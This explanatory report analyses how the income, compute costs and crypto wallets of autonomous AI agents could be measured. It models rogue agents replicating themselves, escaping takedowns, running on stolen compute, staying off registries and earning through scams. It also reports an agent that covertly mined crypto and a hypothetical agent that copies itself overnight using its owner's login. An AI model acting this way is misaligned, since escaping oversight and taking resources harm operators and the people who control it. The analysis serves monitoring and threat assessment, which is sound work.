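# Measuring the earnings and on-chain holdings of autonomous AI agents

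## Why an AI agent's income matters, and how crypto wallets record it

An autonomous AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions over time without a person approving each step. People use such agents to write code, shop and trade, and some developers have given them cryptocurrency wallets so that the agents can pay for services and accept payment by themselves. An agent normally has an owner who pays its bills and can switch it off. A rogue agent is an autonomous AI agent that runs outside the control of any person or organisation answerable for it, but it still has bills to pay.

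An agent's earnings matter because running it costs money. A rogue agent that cannot pay for computing power stops when its money or free access runs out. One that earns more than it spends can keep running after its creator stops paying, and can buy computing power for more copies of itself. Most crypto payments are recorded on public ledgers, so an outsider could in principle watch this happen, though it is harder to say how much they would actually see.

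### From income to copies

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains the concern that an AI agent with an income could keep running without its operator. An AI model needs computing power (compute), which the agent's operator usually supplies today, so the agent runs only as long as the operator keeps supplying it. Once an agent can earn money and buy its own compute, it can carry on even if the operator loses interest or disappears. If it earns more than its own compute costs, it can rent another server and install a copy of itself there. That copy can also earn money and may make more copies. Shutting down one machine then stops only the copy running on it.

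Qu and colleagues reduce the survival of the whole family to a race:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

The left side is the rate at which working copies come online, and the right side is the rate at which anyone takes them down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders remove ten copies a week and that setting up a new one costs $50. The surviving copies then need a total of $500 a week beyond their own running costs to keep their number steady. Income matters because it pays for new copies, but it does not protect an agent with a single point of failure. For example, if an agent runs on one hosting account and the host closes that account, the agent stops, whatever its balance.

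Qu and colleagues list freelance jobs, mass-produced blog posts and trading in shares or crypto as possible sources of revenue. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds prediction markets, job applications, launches of new tokens, scams and requests for donations. Some cloud hosts and some services that sell access to AI models already accept payment in crypto. It is much less clear whether agents can support themselves this way. Qu and colleagues concede that there is limited evidence of agents doing so over long periods in realistic conditions, and *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that it is hard to separate fact from hype when one of the products on sale is a guide to making money with agents.

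*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a test of the buying and copying step. Its network of software nodes starts from one node launched by a human, buys servers with Bitcoin, and is guided only by inherited economic settings. Because the trial used replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market, it tested the mechanism but did not show that such a network would cover its costs with real customers and hosts.

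An agent's profit doesn't necessarily fund more copies of it. Qu and colleagues outline three arrangements: each copy keeps its own wallet and all its revenue, all copies share one wallet with the developer, or each copy keeps a private wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the second and third to appear first because those pay the developer. Under the third, an agent could be very profitable but multiply slowly because the developer takes part of the surplus.

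Concern about AI agents acquiring resources predates today's crypto agents. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" to an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. They built four simple agents and tested them on twelve relevant tasks, of which the agents could complete only the easiest. They warned that these tests could not rule out success by near-future agents.

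METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, calls the threat "rogue replication". In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR named it as one of two key threat models and defined it as AI systems being able to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to prevent those resources from being shut down. METR thought agents developed over the following six months were unlikely to be able to do this. A rogue agent would have to evade fraud teams and police, which takes far more reliability than a coding test, and METR had seen agents that solved hour-long programming problems make catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine. The forecast assumed no break in the trend and covered the period up to around May 2026.

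METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a later assessment, which found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small unauthorised deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. Such a deployment would presumably run on the company's own machines, so it would have no bills to pay and no wallet that could reveal it.

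The only picture of what a whole population of rogue AIs might look like comes from a fictional scenario, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025). It branches off from an earlier scenario of rapid AI progress, and its first wave of rogue AIs appears in mid-2026, after the open release of a capable model. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 of them, of which 70% have the goal of earning money, 20% cyberwarfare, 7% miscellaneous goals and 3% destructive ones. Many start out with crypto from the people who deployed them, spend most of their income on more compute and send some of the rest back. These shares are one author's forecasts and aren't based on a count of real agents. Ånestrand arrives at the 70% by reasoning that agents that seek money get more starting capital and spread more efficiently, so they crowd out the others. If that is right, the typical rogue agent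 with a growing income would be one whose goal is to earn money, and the destructive 3% might hardly show in the totals.

### Two things an agent can copy

"Copying itself" can mean two very different operations, with different costs.

The first is copying the model. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that training produced, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that 500 billion weights take up about one terabyte. An agent that copies weights must move that much data without anyone stopping it, then find machines powerful enough to run the model. It can then run without any AI company's permission.

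The second is copying only the instructions and memory. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, a small set of text files distinguishes one agent from another. These files total about 50 kilobytes, which is some twenty million times smaller. The intelligence comes from a model that a company runs on its own computers and rents out through an API, an interface that programs can call over the internet. In the post's harmless example, Alice asks her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, it uses her login to create a rented server, installs the framework there, copies its files across and starts the second agent. According to the post, RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, described this "API only" threat first.

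An agent that calls a model through an API pays for each call and for a cheap server. The host can shut down the server and the model's provider can refuse the calls, although the agent may then switch to another provider. An agent that runs its own copy of a model's weights does not need a provider, but it has to rent much more expensive hardware or use someone else's without permission.

Theft complicates any attempt to judge agents by their earnings, because an agent on stolen machines can spread with little or no income. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) recounts that researchers at Alibaba found one of their agents opening covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency, without instructions to do so. An API-run agent can also spread with little or no income for a while, using a host's free tier or its owner's credit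 card.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a customer owes an agent $5 for a summary of market news.

The agent, or whoever set it up, first generates a private key, which is a long secret number. Software derives an address from the key. The address is a public string of characters that works rather like an account number. Anyone can send money to it, but only someone with the key can send money out. A wallet is the set of private keys that controls one or more addresses.

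The customer wants to pay in dollars, so she uses a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to hold a fixed value. She goes to an exchange, a business that swaps ordinary money for crypto, and buys USDC, a stablecoin worth about one US dollar. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) finds that USDC is especially common among agents, mostly on Ethereum and the networks built on it, because agents need predictable prices.

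A smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain, records how much USDC each address holds and updates the balances according to fixed rules. The customer's wallet uses her private key to sign an instruction to move 5 USDC from her address to the agent's, then sends the signed instruction to the network.

The network charges a gas fee for processing the instruction. Traditionally, the sender pays it in the chain's own token, which on Ethereum is ether, so a wallet with a thousand USDC and no ether may be unable to send any of it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes programmable wallets that let agents avoid this problem by paying the fee in another token or by using a relayer, an intermediary that submits the transaction.

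The payment settles when the network's computers agree to accept it and add it to the public ledger, which they each keep a copy of. Anyone can look up the two addresses, the amount, the time and the fee, but not the market summary, which was never on the ledger. Nobody can reverse the transfer, even if it was a mistake. Marino and Juels mention an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 worth of crypto and instead sent tokens worth $450,000.

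### Why a wallet is easier to get than a bank account

In the United States, "know your customer" rules require banks and other financial institutions to identify their customers and block dangerous ones. An AI agent has no legal identity to show, but card companies and payment firms already sell products that let it buy things through a person's account. The account still belongs to that person, and the bank can freeze it.

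Software can generate a private key in the same way a person can, without applying for one, and no central office can cancel it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) includes the ability to open accounts and move funds "without registration or identification" among the features of crypto that matter for AI.

This freedom has limits. Exchanges often check identity when someone converts crypto into ordinary money. Some wallets are custodial, so a company holds the keys and can refuse to use them. Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at particular addresses, which makes the form of payment agents use most one of the easier ones to block once someone knows the address. Marino and Juels reply that users can seek out lax exchanges or services that disguise the transaction trail. An agent that buys its compute directly with crypto may never need an exchange.

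A rogue agent would not necessarily rely on crypto, however. Allen and colleagues say that crypto lacks significant traction in payments, and they want its backers to show that it offers agents some advantage over centralised systems. An agent could also use a stolen card or a willing human helper, neither of which would leave a record on a public ledger.

### What the ledger shows, and what it leaves out

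From the entries for one address, an observer can add up what came in, what went out and what remains. It is tempting to take the last figure, since it is the easiest to find, but holdings are a stock, an amount at one moment, while income is a flow over a period. Take two invented agents over one month:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance, supplied by its creator | 100 USDC | 20 USDC |
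| Received from customers | 40 USDC | 90 USDC |
| Paid for compute and other running costs | 55 USDC | 80 USDC |
| Closing balance | 85 USDC | 30 USDC |
| Net income | −15 USDC | +10 USDC |

The first agent has nearly three times as much money as the second, but at its current rate of loss that money will last less than six months. The second agent's revenue covers its running costs (its self-funding ratio, revenue divided by running costs, is above 1), so it could keep running without its creator. Net income here counts only external revenue, which is money from parties that neither the creator nor the agent controls or funds. This excludes the creator's 100 USDC, which is a subsidy, but the ledger doesn't distinguish subsidies from sales because it records both as incoming transfers.

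An agent's holdings can also gain value when it sells no work. Marino and Juels cite Terminal of Truths, an agent whose wallet contained a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT. The agent promoted the coin, and the value of its holding rose above $1 million. Wu reports an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute that put 9,000 hypothetical monetary scenarios to 36 language models. For payments, 53% chose stablecoins, while 79% chose Bitcoin for long-term savings. If working agents did behave this way, their earnings and savings would sit on different ledgers, and a jump in the price of Bitcoin would raise the value of their savings without any new earnings.

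Spending is a poor guide to earnings too. An agent that buys data all day with its employer's money makes many payments but earns nothing. Heavy traffic on x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request with a stablecoin transfer, would be good evidence that software is buying things, but not that the buyers could support themselves.

It can also be hard to tell whose money a wallet holds. A valid signature proves that the right key was used, but not whether an AI agent, a person or a simple script used it, and a person may keep a copy of an agent's key. Some owners list their agents' addresses in public registries, but a rogue agent has good reason to stay off them. Marino and Juels argue that a rogue AI that raised money through routine trading might pass unnoticed among other traders. Even the company that sold it computing power might not know that its customer was a machine.

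## When income covers compute

An observer who has sorted out which money belongs to whom, and who knows every dollar an agent earned and spent last month, can easily work out whether the agent covered its own costs. Whether a population of such agents would grow is harder to tell.

### The arithmetic of growth

For one copy over one month, let $r$ be external revenue, $c$ the compute bill, $o$ other running costs and $s$ any subsidy. The copy's net income is

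$$n = r - c - o$$

and its self-funding ratio is $r/(c+o)$. With the subsidy, the copy's balance changes by $n + s$ over the month.

A population needs two more numbers. Let $k$ be the cost of starting a new copy and $L$ the share of copies that stop working each month because someone takes them down or something breaks. If the copies spend their whole surplus on making more copies, each one pays for $(n+s)/k$ new copies a month, and the population grows at a monthly rate of

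$$g = \frac{n+s}{k} - L$$

This is the race between new copies and takedowns that Qu and colleagues described, with the cost of each new copy written in.

In a hypothetical example, compute costs $300 a month, other costs are $50, a new copy costs $500 and 15% of copies disappear each month. With monthly revenue of $400, a copy has a self-funding ratio of 1.14 and a net income of $50. It needs ten months to save up for a new copy, but the average copy lasts less than seven. The population therefore shrinks by 5% a month, and a thousand copies fall to about 540 after a year, even though each copy is profitable.

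This population needs a net income of $kL$, or $75 per copy, to stay the same size without a subsidy. It grows only if revenue per copy exceeds $425, a self-funding ratio of about 1.21, well above the 1 that a single copy needs.

Now compare a population that lives on its customers with one that lives mostly on a backer's money, keeping the same costs and losses:

| Per copy and month | Paid by customers | Paid mostly by a backer |
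|---|---|---|
| External revenue | $450 | $50 |
| Subsidy | $0 | $400 |
| Net income | +$100 | −$300 |
| Self-funding ratio | 1.29 | 0.14 |
| Money left for new copies | $100 | $100 |
| Growth of the population | +5% | +5% |

Both populations grow from a thousand copies to about 1,800 in a year, and an observer could not tell them apart by server counts or total balances. When the backer stops paying, the first population carries on as before, but the second loses $300 per copy a month and has no savings because it spent its surplus on new copies. Its combined revenue could cover the costs of only about 257 copies, and even those would soon fail unless they took over the customers of the copies that had stopped.

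### Where the formula breaks down

The cost of a new copy, $k$, strongly affects the result. If it were $50 instead of $500, the population with revenue of $400 per copy would grow by 85% a month instead of shrinking. If it were $5,000, each copy would need a surplus of $750 a month to keep the population level. An observer who knew an agent's income exactly but $k$ only roughly could say little about growth.

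The formula also assumes that the thousandth copy earns as much as the first. In practice the copies would compete for customers. If revenue per copy starts at $450 and falls by $1 for every hundred copies, the population stops growing at 2,500 copies, when revenue per copy reaches $425. As the population grows from 1,000 to 2,500 copies, its total revenue more than doubles, while its growth rate falls from 3% a month to zero.

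Averages can also hide growth. Suppose half the copies earn $800 a month and the other half earn nothing. Mean revenue is still $400, so the formula gives a 5% decline. But if each copy keeps its own wallet and passes on whatever made it profitable, the successful half grows by 75% a month while the others run out of money. A few very profitable wallets may therefore deserve more attention than the mean.

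Full reinvestment is also a strong assumption. If a developer took half the surplus of the customer-funded population in the table, the population would shrink by 5% instead of growing by 5%. Losses also wouldn't arrive at a steady 15% a month. Copies that use the same host or AI provider could all stop on the same day, even after a year of steady growth.

### What compute cost in 2026

Whether a $300 monthly compute bill is realistic depends on what the agent runs. An agent with its own copy of a model has to rent GPUs, the chips that most AI models run on. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October prices for the H100, an older Nvidia GPU. The hourly price was $2.74 in an index of transactions and $3.53 at the median of 36 advertised rates. Renting one H100 for a full 730-hour month would cost about $2,000 at the first price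 and $2,580 at the second. At the lower price, $300 a month pays for about three and a half hours a day.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model in *Personality Self-Replicators* would need at least 13 of them, which would cost about $26,000 a month at the transaction price. Compressing the model would reduce the cost, and sharing the chips among many agents could make the cost per agent far lower. But an agent running a large model only for itself would still need a high income.

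GPU rents rose for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts H100 contracts at $1.45 to $1.95 an hour in October 2025 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the rise at 40% and attributes it to demand for Anthropic's Claude models, wider use of open models and AI companies' fundraising. Rent for the newer B300 rose from $4.55 to $7.72 an hour in the year to the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. It then fell to $7.19 in late November, after new US export rules left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also reports falling rents.

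The measures differ on the size of the rise. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H100 rents rose 35% between January and October, while rents for the H200, a later chip, rose 160%. But SemiAnalysis's composite H100 index stayed at about $2.80 from November 2025 to March 2026, even as contract prices climbed. The median advertised price in October was also 29% above the transaction price. An estimate of an agent's compute bill based on public prices can be expected to have an error of roughly that size, in addition to any error in the number of chips the agent uses.

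SemiAnalysis marks on-demand H100 capacity as sold out from February to April 2026. The growth formula assumes that an agent can always turn $k$ dollars into a new copy, but an agent that needed H100s at short notice in those months might have had the money and found no server.

### Cheaper tokens and the cost of a finished job

An agent that uses a company's model through an API pays by the token, which here means a fragment of text, not a crypto token. Margot Stakenborg, who modelled the economics of AI agents on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2026, estimated that one model call costs between 2 and 55 cents, depending on the model and how much text the agent sends. At her central figure of 22 cents, $300 buys about 1,360 calls. She assumes an agent needs 80 calls to do an hour of human work, so $300 a month covers work that would take a human about 17 hours.

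Phillips (2026) notes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices then fell while GPU rents rose. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November that token prices had dropped nearly 60% since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). The two prices can move in opposite directions because a chip's cost per token is its hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. If the rent doubles and better software quadruples the output, each token costs half as much to make. S&P Global Energy now publishes daily prices for four Nvidia chips, both per GPU-hour and per million output tokens.

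Efficiency is only part of the explanation. The Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *AI* (2026), also points to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. It cites Axios's judgement that the industry is selling AI at a loss and that the losses are growing. If that is right, investors are paying part of the compute bill of every agent that uses an API, including any rogue agents. When the price war ends, $c$ could rise sharply. In the invented example, a rise from $300 to $450 would lift the revenue needed for growth from $425 to $575.

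A lower price per token doesn't have to make a finished job cheaper. For an agent that retries until it succeeds,

$$\text{cost per finished job} = \frac{\text{price per token} \times \text{tokens per attempt} + \text{cost of checking}}{\text{chance of success}}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers and no cost for checking results, that a million tokens cost $10, each attempt uses 200,000 tokens and half the attempts succeed. A finished job costs $4. The price then falls 60% to $4 per million, but the agent switches to a model that reasons at greater length and uses 600,000 tokens per attempt. A finished job now costs $4.80 if the success rate stays the same, or $3 if the longer reasoning raises it to 80%. Agents tend to resend their growing history to the model at every step, so a job with twice as many steps can use much more than twice the tokens.

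Some evidence suggests that costs per job did fall. Ara Kharazian, chief economist at the payments company Ramp, says in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that businesses can now get a lot of work out of a fairly cheap model, and that the heaviest users of AI are slowing their spending the most. Total spending slowed sharply while usage soared. This is consistent with cheaper jobs, though spending totals don't include the number of jobs completed.

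Even a real fall in cost might not raise an agent's net income. Its competitors can buy the same cheap tokens, and so can its customers, who may decide to do the work themselves. If the price of a news summary falls as fast as the cost of writing one, the agent is no better off.

### Do running costs hold dangerous agents back?

Stakenborg argues that they do, at least for now, because unreliable agents are an expensive way to get long jobs done.

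Her argument starts from $T_{50}$, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent completes half the time. For a task of length $t$, she takes the chance of success to be

$$P = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}$$

If $\kappa$ is 1, the agent is as likely to fail in its tenth hour as in its first. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this constant failure rate based on METR's test results. Gus Hamilton's later reanalysis found that a lower $\kappa$ fits about as well, which would mean that agents become less likely to fail once they get through the early hours. Stakenborg uses 0.7. With either value, the expected number of attempts, $1/P$, rises quickly with the length of the task, while a human's pay rises only in proportion to it.

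With a $T_{50}$ of five hours and a human wage of $150 an hour, an agent succeeds at an eight-hour job 38% of the time, and the compute for one success costs $369, against $1,200 for the human. At a 40-hour job it succeeds 5% of the time, and compute per success costs about $13,700, against $6,000 for the human. Someone also has to check each attempt. If checking takes a fifth of the job's length, it adds $30 per hour of job length to the $17.60 for compute. Each success at the 40-hour job then costs about $37,000, most of it for checking, which cheaper tokens would do little to reduce.

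A rogue agent could use a second AI to check its work. In Stakenborg's model, such a pair earns $2–3 million a year once $T_{50}$ reaches 40 hours. The pair would first have to find clients and set up a business, which she treats as a 160-hour plan with a 16% chance of success per attempt. She concludes that the pair could support itself but would usually fail at long plans of its own, so it would be an economic nuisance and not an existential threat unless $\kappa$ improved.

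The point about long jobs is sound, but the five-hour starting figure soon became outdated. In May 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Changing only that figure in the formula to 16 hours, a 40-hour job succeeds 27% of the time and needs about $2,600 of compute, well under the human's $6,000. Human checks raise the total to about $7,100. Whether the agent undercuts a human on a week's work therefore now depends on whether it pays someone to check. A rogue agent may prefer to deliver bad work and lose some clients. The 160-hour plan still succeeds only about 3% of the time, though at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 27% of the time. METR's figure comes largely from software tasks with clear right answers, so an agent might do worse at finding clients.

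The estimate of a multimillion-dollar income is much less certain. It relies on guesses about how many clients leave after bad work, and it assumes that $6,000 jobs keep coming. The pair's modelled profit of $237,000 a month would pay for 474 new copies at $500 each, but such jobs would run out long before all those copies had work.

Stakenborg also leaves deliberate misuse out of her analysis, and fraud doesn't fit the model well. A scam message is a very short job, and nobody checks its quality before paying. If an attempt costs 5 cents and one in a thousand brings in $200, the agent spends $50 for each success and makes a $150 profit. The cost of long plans limits what such an agent can do with its money more than it limits how much it can earn.

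### Agents that don't pay for compute

When an agent runs on someone else's server or a stolen API key, the victim pays for its compute, so the growth condition is much easier to meet. In the invented example, setting $c$ to zero cuts the revenue needed for growth from $425 to $125. If the agent also steals the machines for its new copies, it may need no revenue at all, and its wallets could stay empty while the population grows. Suppose each copy takes over one new machine every five months on average. That adds 20% a month, and with losses of 15% the population grows by 5%, the same rate as the customer-funded one in the table.

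Theft also distorts the self-funding ratio. Suppose an agent earns $50, spends $50 on other costs and steals compute that would have cost $300. Its ratio is 1 if we count only what it pays, which is the right figure for as long as the theft continues. Including the stolen compute lowers the ratio to 0.14, which shows how badly the agent would do if it had to pay. Stolen compute works like a subsidy, except that the person paying for it wants it to end.

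The main weakness of relying on stolen compute is the risk of losing it. Owners notice strange bills and slow machines, and an AI company can cancel a stolen key at once, so agents that steal compute should expect a higher $L$ than agents that pay for it. If 60% of copies disappeared each month, every ten copies would have to capture six new machines a month to keep their numbers level. Higher rents give owners more reason to look for theft, since a single B300 was worth about $5,200 a month at the late-November price. But a small agent that adds a few dollars a day to a large company's API bill could go unnoticed for a long time. An observer who finds little income therefore can't conclude that a population is weak without also knowing how it gets its compute.

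## Finding agent wallets through labels and public registries

Measuring what agents earn on a blockchain requires a list of addresses that belong to them. The ledger doesn't show which payments an AI made, so the list has to come from labels that somebody has attached to addresses. Estimates of agent income therefore leave out any agent that nobody has labelled.

### Where labels come from

The simplest source for an agent's wallet address is its owner, who may publish it on a website or social media, often because customers or fans want to pay the agent or watch it trade. The AI-run influencer Luna, for instance, paid prizes to fans from a publicly known wallet. Such a disclosure is good evidence that the agent uses that address, but the owner can leave out a second wallet that holds most of the money.

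Launch platforms, which set up agents for their users, can supply many addresses at once. A platform may publish a list, or its smart contracts may create wallets in a way that anyone can recognise on the ledger. Analytics firms collect these disclosures, add guesses based on patterns of activity, and publish the results as tags. A tag that a firm copied from the owner's website is not independent confirmation of what the website says.

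The largest public source for finding agent wallets is a set of registries that follow the ERC-8004 standard, which some papers call EIP-8004. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in *ERC-8004* so that agents from different organisations could find one another and decide whom to trust. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and has since spread to more than twenty other networks. The standard describes an identity registry, a reputation registry for feedback, and a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no working validation registry on the three networks they studied up to mid-May 2026, which leaves the identity and reputation registries.

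### What an identity record holds

Registering an agent creates a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique digital item that one address owns and can sell or give away. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026), a guide from a blockchain infrastructure company, each record has four main parts:

- a number that identifies the agent
- the owner's address, which holds the token and can change the record
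- a link to a file with the agent's name, description and services, usually including web addresses where customers can reach them
- the agent wallet, which is the address the agent uses to sign and act.

The owner and the agent have separate addresses so that the owner's key can stay somewhere safe while the agent's key is stored on a server. Alchemy, which sells blockchain services to developers, advises giving an agent limited, temporary permission to sign rather than the private key itself. An agent set up this way has its own labelled address, but a person can still cut off its access to the money there.

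The registry automatically sets the agent wallet to the address that registered the agent. If Alice registers her agent from the address where she keeps her savings, that address becomes the agent wallet. She can replace it with a new address, whose key must sign to show consent. If she sells the identity to Bob, the registry clears the entry, which stays empty until Bob sets his own wallet.

If the wallet entry is blank, an observer has only the owner's address. That address might hold the owner's trading profits and the earnings of other agents, so its balance is weak evidence of what this agent earns or holds. An entry that matches the owner's address is not much more useful, since it may just be the default. If the two addresses differ, somebody deliberately chose the second one, but the observer still can't tell whether an AI agent uses it.

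The record can also omit income on other networks. An earlier version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification allowed an agent's file to list wallets on any network, including networks where the agent had not registered. Anyone who checks only the main wallet would miss payments to the others.

### How many registrations lead to an agent

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities on 26 active networks on 3 August 2026. BNB Smart Chain had 61.61% of the identities but only 2.22% of the feedback. Base, a network built on Ethereum, had 10.50% of the identities and 79.46% of the feedback. Base had about ten feedback records per identity, while BNB Smart Chain had one for every twenty identities.

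These counts are less solid than they look. Xiong and colleagues had counted the same registries on three networks in May:

| Network | Identities, May (Xiong and colleagues) | Identities, August (Jin and colleagues) | Feedback, May (Xiong and colleagues) | Feedback, August (Jin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 238,206 | 29,444 | 11,705 |
| Base | 50,985 | 40,591 | 122,798 | 418,959 |
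| Ethereum | 32,343 | 29,172 | 3,058 | 3,209 |

Base and Ethereum have fewer identities in August than in May, and feedback on BNB Smart Chain falls by 60%, even though entries on a blockchain normally stay there. The most likely reason is that the studies used different methods. Xiong and colleagues read every registration and feedback event from the blockchains, while Jin and colleagues took totals from a public registry interface, which may have left some entries out. In both studies, BNB Smart Chain has a smaller share of feedback than of identities, but the gap is much smaller in May, when it had 52% of the identities on these three networks and 19% of the feedback.

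Jin and colleagues checked whether identities led to active wallets, but only for those that publish a service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to call outside tools. These 20,922 identities made up about 5% of the total. They drew separate random samples on Celo, Base and BNB Smart Chain, 746 identities in all. They looked up each identity's agent wallet, used the owner's address if the entry was blank, and removed duplicates, which left 605 wallets. Of these, 445 (74%) had sent at least one successful transaction between 1 January and 1 August 2026.

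The 74% doesn't apply to the other 95% of identities. It is also too high for MCP publishers on those three networks, because Celo has the most publishers and the lowest share of active wallets (40%) but supplied less than a third of the sample. Weighting each network by its number of publishers lowers the figure to roughly 63%.

Sending one transaction is also a weak test of activity. Registering an identity is itself a transaction, so an address that registered its own agent directly would count as active even if it never did anything else. Some of the 160 inactive wallets, meanwhile, may have had income. In an x402 payment, the buyer signs an authorisation and an intermediary usually submits it, so the seller can collect money without sending a transaction. Jin and colleagues also could not classify 52% of the active wallets' transactions.

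Xiong and colleagues used a different test. For all 173,473 registrations in their data, they checked for a readable file in the correct format that named at least one service. Only 3% of identities on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base passed, or about 12,000 identities (7% of the total). Their abstract calls these services "live", but the test only required the file to declare a service, so the number of working agents could be lower. It could also be higher if some agents work without a proper file.

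*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agent identities on Ethereum, all registered within eight hours on 29 January 2026. It records each identity's owner, agent wallet, registration cost, early transfers, services and feedback. When Liu checked the identities about ten weeks later, 7,856 had no link to a file, and only 72 had a file that his software could read. Researchers could use the addresses to look up payments, but the dataset contains no income figures. Registrations from a launch-day rush are also a poor guide to later ones.

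### Feedback is a weak sign of real customers

Keeping only agents with feedback would not reliably weed out empty registrations, because almost anyone can supply feedback. A reviewer submits a number and up to two tags that name what it measures, such as "uptime", and can add a link to a file with proof of payment. The earlier specification required the agent to authorise each reviewer and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The current contract has neither rule. It only prevents an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating their own agent, and they can get around that by using a new address.

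Between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback that Xiong and colleagues examined on each network had no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent even one USDC transfer of the type that x402 uses. The researchers also traced each reviewer's address to the address that first funded it. They flagged reviewers with a common source as Sybils, meaning multiple identities run by one party. These made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without feedback from the flagged reviewers, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have none.

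Those percentages may be too high because two strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange could appear to share a funder, even though the test ignores funding from smart contracts. The largest groups look more suspicious, since their reviewers moved across many agents and reused the same scores and tags. Faking a good score is also cheap. On Base, one more top rating would cost about a quarter of a cent and raise a typical agent's average to 90 out of 100.

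In Liu's data, a single address wrote 645 of the 980 feedback records, nearly all about whether agents were reachable or trustworthy. The address probably belonged to an automated monitoring service. Its ratings may be honest and accurate, but they aren't evidence that anyone bought anything.

Some feedback looks like income data. On Base, 732 records are tagged "revenues", with a median value of about 1,660, presumably in dollars, but nobody checks these claims. The x402 payments that Xiong and colleagues could attribute to individual agents on Base were far smaller, with a median of $0.70 per agent and a mean of $16.74. The revenue claims could still be true, because they may concern different agents or other kinds of payment. But the payments are better evidence, because someone actually moved the money. Even the mean, which covers up to three months, is only about a twentieth of one month's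 $300 compute bill in the earlier example.

### Labelling errors and their effect on income

The registry does not test whether an AI model is behind a registration, so if a human trader or someone with a simple trading script registers an address, the profits look like agent income. Among Ethereum registrations with usable descriptions, about a quarter did not describe an agent. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) sets out a standard for checking registered agents' code, websites and wallets, among other things, but a wallet can pass a security check while a person operates it. Even a correct label does not show that an agent is independent of its operator. Allen and colleagues point out that a wallet lets an agent pay without asking for approval each time but does not stop the operator from shutting the agent down.

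Another error is to treat one operator's many identities as many independent agents. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 identities, nearly half the total in May. Ten owners held just over half of Liu's 10,000 identities. Counting each identity as an agent inflates the number of agents and lowers their calculated average income, but it doesn't change total income if the observer counts each wallet once. If fifty identities share a wallet that received $1,000, adding up income by identity gives $50,000.

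An observer can also make the opposite mistake and count many operators as one. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new identities on Base, then transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Someone who looked only at the first recipient would attribute them all to a single operator. Olas, another platform, keeps 605 identities in a shared contract, each linked to a separate service, so the owner's address doesn't show who runs which agent.

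Dormant registrations distort averages and growth rates. If 100 working agents earn $400 a month each and the list also includes 900 empty identities, mean income is $40 and median income is zero. A burst of new registrations can also look like a growing population of agents. These entries are fairly easy to filter out, since an observer can check whether a service responds and whether the wallet receives money. An identity that still has no file after a few days is probably safe to drop, because most owners who added one late did so within a day.

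### Agents that never register

An observer can correct those errors by examining entries on the list, but this won't reveal agents that never registered. Many honest agents are missing for ordinary reasons. Their owners may take card payments, see no benefit in registering, or use a different registry. Ethereum's *Minimal Agent Registry*, a draft standard, would allow separate registries.

A rogue agent has a stronger reason to stay off every list, since a label would make its money easier to watch and freeze. Missing agents are therefore the most serious problem in measuring a rogue population. Suppose there are 50,000 legitimate agents, of which 90% register, and 100 rogue agents, of which 1% do. If the rogue population grows tenfold while the legitimate population grows by 2%, the list gains nine rogue agents and 900 legitimate ones.

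Comparing lists doesn't solve this. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then catching a second group and seeing how many have marks. The same method for two lists of agents gives

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

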